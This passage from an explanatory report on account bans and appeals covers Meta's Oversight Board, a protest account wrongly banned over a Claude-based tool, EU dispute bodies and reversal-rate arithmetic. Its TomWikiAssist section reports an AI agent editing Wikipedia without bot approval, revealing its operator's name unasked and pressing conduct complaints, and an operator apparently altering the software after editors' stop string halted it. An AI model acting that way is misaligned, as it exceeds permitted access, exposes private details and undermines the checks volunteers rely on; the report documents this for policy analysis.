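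Even the published rules were hard to follow. One Meta page listed a 30-day posting ban at five strikes, and another listed it at ten.

According to the Board, Meta answered all of the Board's questions and described its approach as a balance of "user education and rehabilitation, transparency, proportionality and timeliness". MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* quotes Meta's first public reply, in which Meta welcomed the decision, noted that the Board had upheld the ban, and promised an update after a review. WMAR's *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook* reported that Meta had 60 days to respond to the recommendations. But the Board's text contains only "guiding principles" because the case was a pilot, and Meta may not have had to respond to those.

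The Oversight Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases. On 2 December it announced the next one, about an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture, in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). Meta referred both cases itself, and the owner of the second account never appealed. The Board's current rules don't let it hear appeals from people whose accounts were banned, so neither case directly tests Meta's appeals process.

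#### An AI tool and a protest

In the clearest recent error involving an AI tool, Meta took down the Instagram account of the No Kings coalition on 17 October 2026, during a day of protests and early voting events that the coalition was organising in the United States. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, first blamed unusually frequent posting, sharing or commenting. A day later he said Meta's security systems had mistaken the activity of a tool built on Claude, Anthropic's language model, for a bot attack. According to his statement, which The New Republic's *Meta Defends Blocking No Kings’ Instagram in the Middle of Event* quotes, the tool had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts at about four times the usual volume.

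Stone said an automated second check restored the page about an hour after the ban. The coalition said its page was gone for about 90 minutes, and its organisers couldn't log in until 5:33 pm New York time (Mint's *Outrage as Meta mistakenly suspends ‘No Kings Coalition’ Instagram account*). Stone didn't identify who was running the tool, and the coalition rejected his explanation.

If the explanation is right, the software did detect automation. The mistake was the penalty, because limiting how fast the account could read would have dealt with the traffic and left the page up. The case also qualifies the Oversight Board's point about automated appeals, since a second automated check can catch an error, presumably when it uses information that the first one lacked.

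### Complaints and outside dispute bodies in the EU

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users at least six months to complain about a restriction, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and platforms can't leave them to software alone. Small companies are exempt, so a forum with a handful of moderators probably wouldn't have to run a complaint system, but it would still have to give reasons for its restrictions.

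Users who disagree with the platform can also go to an out-of-court dispute settlement body, an independent organisation certified by a national regulator. There were eleven in September, all free for users, according to Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*. The platform pays the fees, whichever side wins. The decisions aren't binding, so the platform's only duty towards the body is to engage in good faith, according to Hughes (2026), in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*. Hughes runs one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin.

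The law allows up to 90 days for an ordinary dispute. Appeals Centre Europe reported an average of a few weeks in its *Transparency Report* (2025). In its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), published on 17 November, it claims to have cut that average by a further two weeks. It received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026, and its team of case reviewers in Dublin has more than doubled in recent months.

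The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content* shows that few of these disputes led to an actual review. The centre initially judged fewer than half of them, about 19,600, to be eligible, and it issued more than 16,800 decisions.

| What happened | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The centre reviewed the content | Nearly 5,000 | Against the platform in 74% |
| The platform didn't send the content | 10,000, mainly account suspensions | For the user by default |
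| The case fell outside the law's scope | 1,950 | For the platform |

Most suspended users who got a decision therefore won because the platform hadn't sent anything, and nobody outside the platform examined whether they deserved the suspension. The centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content that were no longer public and received two. A default win might still help a user a lot if the platform restored the account, but the centre says it is unclear how often platforms carry out its decisions.

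The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, written by consultants and published on 13 November, identifies five problem areas: eligibility, fees, delivery of case material, implementation, and how platforms tell users that the dispute settlement bodies exist. It concludes that the system works but depends on better cooperation between platforms and these bodies.

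This is weak evidence about AI agents, because the centre's published breakdown doesn't separate out accounts that platforms banned as bots. Such bans would be especially hard for an outside body to judge, because it would need connection logs and timing data to decide whether a program ran an account, and platforms already fail to hand over simple posts.

### Why reversal rates are not error rates

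The European Commission reported that outside bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. The latest overturn rate from one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, is 74%. Platforms reversed 30% of the decisions that users challenged internally. These rates cover only challenged decisions, so they don't show how often platforms make mistakes overall.

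On the hypothetical forum with the loose threshold, 196 of 376 bans (52%) are wrong. For these same bans, 81% of appeals are well-founded if a tenth of the agents appeal, and 30% are if all of them do.

Let *e* be the share of all restrictions that are wrong, *w* the share of wrongly restricted users who appeal, and *r* the share of rightly restricted users who appeal. If every appeal gets the right answer, then:

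reversal rate = (e × w) / (e × w + (1 − e) × r)

The reversal rate equals *e*, the share of restrictions that are wrong, only when wrongly and correctly restricted users are equally likely to appeal. Suppose a platform reverses 30% of appealed decisions. If wrongly restricted users are four times as likely to appeal as correctly restricted users, about 10% of the platform's restrictions are wrong. If spammers automate their appeals and are four times as likely to appeal as wrongly restricted users, about 63% are wrong.

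Actual reversals also cover different kinds of mistakes, because Appeals Centre Europe hears complaints about harmful content that a platform left up as well as about wrongful removals. It found a violation in 86% of 1,000 cases where platforms had kept a suspected scam online after a report, so perhaps 860 of its roughly 3,700 reversals on content were missed scams. Counting the 10,000 default wins as reversals too would raise the rate from 74% to about 91% (13,700 of 15,000), although nobody had reviewed those cases. Conversely, a platform that rejects appeals by rerunning the same software will report few reversals, however many mistakes it makes.

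Meta has published estimates of wrongful removals that don't rely on appeals, but they are easy to confuse. According to SmarterArticles, a Meta executive estimated in January 2025 that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. Later company reports put wrongful removals below 0.1% of all content, including posts that were never removed. Both figures could be true. For example, if Meta removed 0.5% of posts and 15% of those removals were wrong, the wrongful removals would be 0.075% of all posts.

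The random audits described earlier can estimate the error rate because moderators pick the cases, whether or not users complain. Appeals are better for finding particular rules that have gone wrong.

### TomWikiAssist

In March 2026, volunteer editors at Wikipedia had to decide how to handle a blocked AI agent that kept arguing. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* covers most of the events, and Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026) adds the operator's side.

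The account TomWikiAssist edited pages about AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several new articles. Volunteers, who check every new article on Wikipedia, recognised the writing as AI-generated and raised the issue on 6 March. The Wikipedian dates the account's first edits to that week, but the agent later wrote that it had been editing "for weeks".

Shortly afterwards the agent replied that it was built on Claude and ran on OpenClaw, the program that most agents on Moltbook use. It added a statement to its user page saying that an AI agent operated the account and took responsibility for checking its sources.

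One editor posted a string of characters designed to stop the agent, TomWikiAssist, by triggering Claude's safety features. The agent stopped posting, and another editor blocked its account indefinitely. Wikipedia requires approval for bots, which TomWikiAssist did not have, and already forbade writing new articles from scratch with AI.

Blocked accounts on Wikipedia can usually still write on their own talk page. Less than a week later, the editor who had imposed the block asked there what the agent had been for. The agent answered at length a day later and gave what it claimed was its operator's full name, which nobody had asked for. An editor tried the stop string again, without success, and later found signs in public code records that the operator had changed the software between the attempts.

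The agent then posted a section headed "Conduct concerns". It cited Wikipedia's civility rules because an editor had called it a "clanker", and the harassment rules because of the stop string. It also argued that asking who ran it was an attack on a private person. The block prevented it from filing the complaint on the administrators' noticeboard, so it invited any uninvolved editor to do so.

**Loss of talk-page access.** Wikipedia's volunteers then removed its ability to edit even its own talk page.

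**Public posts.** The agent published its version of events in a blog post titled "The Interrogation" and posted a warning about the stop string on Moltbook. It did accept the block, writing "I hadn't filed for approval, I was editing at scale, I got blocked. Fair."

The operator, an executive at a financial technology company, told the website 404 Media that he had deployed the agent because he thought important material was missing from Wikipedia. He called the ban an overreaction. He also said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, so the posts are poor evidence of what an agent does without prompting. On 20 March, after these events, English Wikipedia adopted a broader rule against using language models to write or rewrite articles, with narrow exceptions for copy-editing one's own text and for translation.

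#### Who may appeal for an agent

TomWikiAssist accepted its block but objected to how editors had treated it, so its complaint wasn't really an appeal. Complaints about conduct are worth separating from appeals, because if an editor behaves badly on a talk page, another editor can raise that without giving the agent any standing of its own, and can use the agent's text to find the evidence.

Any discussion about lifting the block has to be with the operator, because only the operator can change the agent's instructions, apply for approval or promise that the edits will stop. An agent can write the same promise, but nobody can hold the agent to it. In this case, the operator seems to have changed the software during the dispute.

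Requiring an operator to come forward has drawbacks. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing editors' real identities, and nobody could be sure that the name the agent gave was correct. If a forum published the operator's name with each appeal, an agent could expose its owner or falsely name a stranger as its operator. The forum can instead accept the operator's contact details privately and show only that a responsible person has confirmed the appeal.

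People whom the forum has mistaken for agents have no operator to name, so they need a separate way to appeal directly, perhaps after a quick check that they are human. Operators of hidden agents will also use this route, since one person can pass the check for many accounts. One Wikipedia editor argued that volunteers should treat an agent and a person pretending to be one the same way. That is sensible when deciding whether to block an account, but the outcome of an appeal should depend on whether a person or an agent was using it.

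#### How much volunteer time

A general discussion about AI agents among Wikipedia's editors began in mid-February and had drawn over 140 comments from more than 36 people by the time The Wikipedian wrote about it. If each person spent only an hour on it, the discussion took more than 36 hours of unpaid work. In seconds, an agent can add a page of argument that cites rules by name, and each page seems to deserve a careful answer.

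A forum can limit appeals in advance, for example to one statement of up to 300 words per restriction and one decision by a moderator with a short reason, with no further replies. A person with a good case can usually make it in 300 words. For registered agents, the limit could apply per operator, so that an operator who had 80 agents restricted for the same reason would get a single appeal.

Limiting discussion would have spared Wikipedia's editors some work, but it could also have deprived them of information that helped them understand the agent. Its talk-page answers revealed its purpose, its software and possibly its operator. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was ignoring warnings and hiding its connection behind home internet addresses. It stopped editing without explanation, and its block led to no argument and no useful information.

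### Shortening the wait

**Deadlines.** A deadline matters only if something happens when the forum misses it. Suppose the forum promises an answer within ten days and lifts the ban if it fails to give one. If every agent appeals, the moderators hear 80 of 258 appeals a day, and the other 178 accounts, about 54 people and 124 agents, return without review when the deadline passes. If a wrongful ban is nine times as bad as a missed agent, lifting these bans is still better than keeping them, because bans are worthwhile only when at least 90% of the accounts are agents, and here only about 70% are. But operators would soon learn that an appeal turns a permanent ban into a ten-day one, and more agents would appeal. The forum's software also has to lift the ban automatically, or users could win by default and stay banned. Users have won 10,000 cases by default at Appeals Centre Europe, and it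 is unclear whether any of their accounts were reopened.

**Partial access.** The forum could make the wait less harmful without shortening it by replacing the ban during an appeal with the cap of two comments a day, which prevents 80% of an agent's harm and does 0.1 units of harm to a wrongly restricted person. If every agent appeals, the cap on one day's appeals does 78 × 0.1 units of harm to the people and lets the agents do 180 × 0.2, for a total of about 44 units. Keeping the ban for ten days does 78 × 0.9, or about 70 units, of harm to the people, if a ten-day ban does a tenth of the harm of a permanent one.

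The result reverses for slow agents, because the cap might prevent only 10% of their harm, and its total loss rises to about 170 units. Read-only mode, which the Oversight Board suggested, works better against them and also lets the member read replies and follow the appeal. Either way, people should be able to download their own posts and contacts, since several of Meta's users complained of losing those along with their accounts.

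**Priority by harm.** A correct decision the morning after the No Kings protests would have been almost no use. The Oversight Board (2026) said in a statement on 20 October that Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the error. It also asked why Meta had not put the coalition's accounts in its cross-check programme, which gives selected accounts a human review before any restriction. The programme protects people whom the platform already considers important, but someone like a wrongly banned shopkeeper has to find a journalist to take up the case.

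The forum could instead put appeals from established members first. Suppose 60% of wrongly banned appellants have been members for over a year, but only 5% of the agents have. With every agent appealing, these older accounts produce about 56 appeals a day, and the moderators can answer all of them the same day. They also have time for 24 of the remaining 202, and about four of those 24 come from wrongly banned people. In total, they answer appeals from about 51 wrongly banned people a day instead of 24. However, new members wait much longer, and old accounts become more attractive to buy.

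A different reviewer is more likely to catch a mistake, because the same moderator or software would probably repeat it. If a moderator wrongly upholds 5% of bans on innocent people and a second moderator makes independent mistakes at the same rate, only 0.25% of these people lose twice. The second moderator's mistakes are independent only if they read the appeal before seeing the first verdict, and even then both may get the same hard cases wrong. Moderators on Reddit disputed one logged case in seven. A team of five usually has someone available who wasn't involved, though the appeal may have to wait until the following week.

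Software can handle some appeals if the forum lets it grant them but never refuse them. An automated check like the one that restored No Kings could reverse the obvious mistakes within an hour and leave the rest for people. Operators would test the check for weaknesses, so its standard for restoring an account should be at least as strict as the standard for taking no action against a newly suspected one.

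**Deposits.** A refundable deposit can discourage hopeless appeals. Let *q* be the chance of winning, *V* the value of the account to its owner, and *d* the deposit, which the forum keeps if the appeal fails. An appeal is worth making when q × V > (1 − q) × d. With a deposit of five euros, an innocent person with a 95% chance of winning will appeal if the account is worth more than 26 cents. An operator whose agent has a 5% chance will appeal only if the account is worth more than 95 euros, and most replacement accounts cost well under one euro.

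The calculation assumes that people trust the appeals process. If our innocent member has read about appeals being refused within minutes and puts her chances at 10%, she will appeal only if the account is worth more than 45 euros to her. Many people in her position will give up. Some people also can't pay online. On larger platforms in the EU, complaints must be free, so a deposit would not be allowed.

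Evidence for such fees comes from a laboratory game that the economist Lenka Fiala and the law professor Martin Husovec ran in 2018 and 2019. Players acted out content moderation, and providers made more accurate decisions when there was an outside dispute process. Complainants in the game paid a noticeable fee, which the provider refunded if they won, and the outcome was binding. Under the final EU law, decisions aren't binding, and a fee is optional and nominal. Sullivan and colleagues report that competition between the dispute bodies then drove the fee to zero. Appeals Centre Europe announced a five-euro fee but never charged it, and Hungary's body dropped a fee of about ten euros in 2026.

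Sullivan and colleagues argue that the lack of a fee now encourages quantity over quality. They work with a group of platforms, which pay for the disputes, so they have an interest in reducing the number. The centre's figures show that more than half of the disputes it receives aren't eligible at first assessment, which fits their argument. Its 74% reversal rate fits less well with the idea that users bring frivolous cases.

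**Automatic reversal.** When one rule causes a batch of mistakes, the forum shouldn't wait for each affected member to appeal. The rule against repeated posts wrongly banned 300 members who had shared a flood warning. If 40% appealed, the moderators would spend a day and a half on 120 nearly identical cases, and the other 180 members would stay banned. It would be better to lift all 300 bans together, using the record of which rule caused each one.

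Deciding when to lift all of a rule's restrictions is hard. At the usual appeal rates, if a rule is right 90% of the time, about 31% of appeals are well-founded, so a much higher share would be a reason to suspect the rule. But if every agent appeals, the share for the same rule falls to about 4%, so a faulty rule could still have a low reversal rate. When successful appeals rise, the forum should pause the rule and check a random sample of everything it restricted, including accounts that never appealed. If most of the sample is innocent, the forum can lift all the restrictions. Some agents will get back in, but the software can flag them again under its other rules.

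The reversal also has to be complete. Discord's reviewers cleared users, but their bans stayed in place, and the organisers of the No Kings page could not use it until hours after Meta restored it. A forum that immediately deletes the data of banned accounts cannot restore them, so it should keep the data until the appeal period ends.
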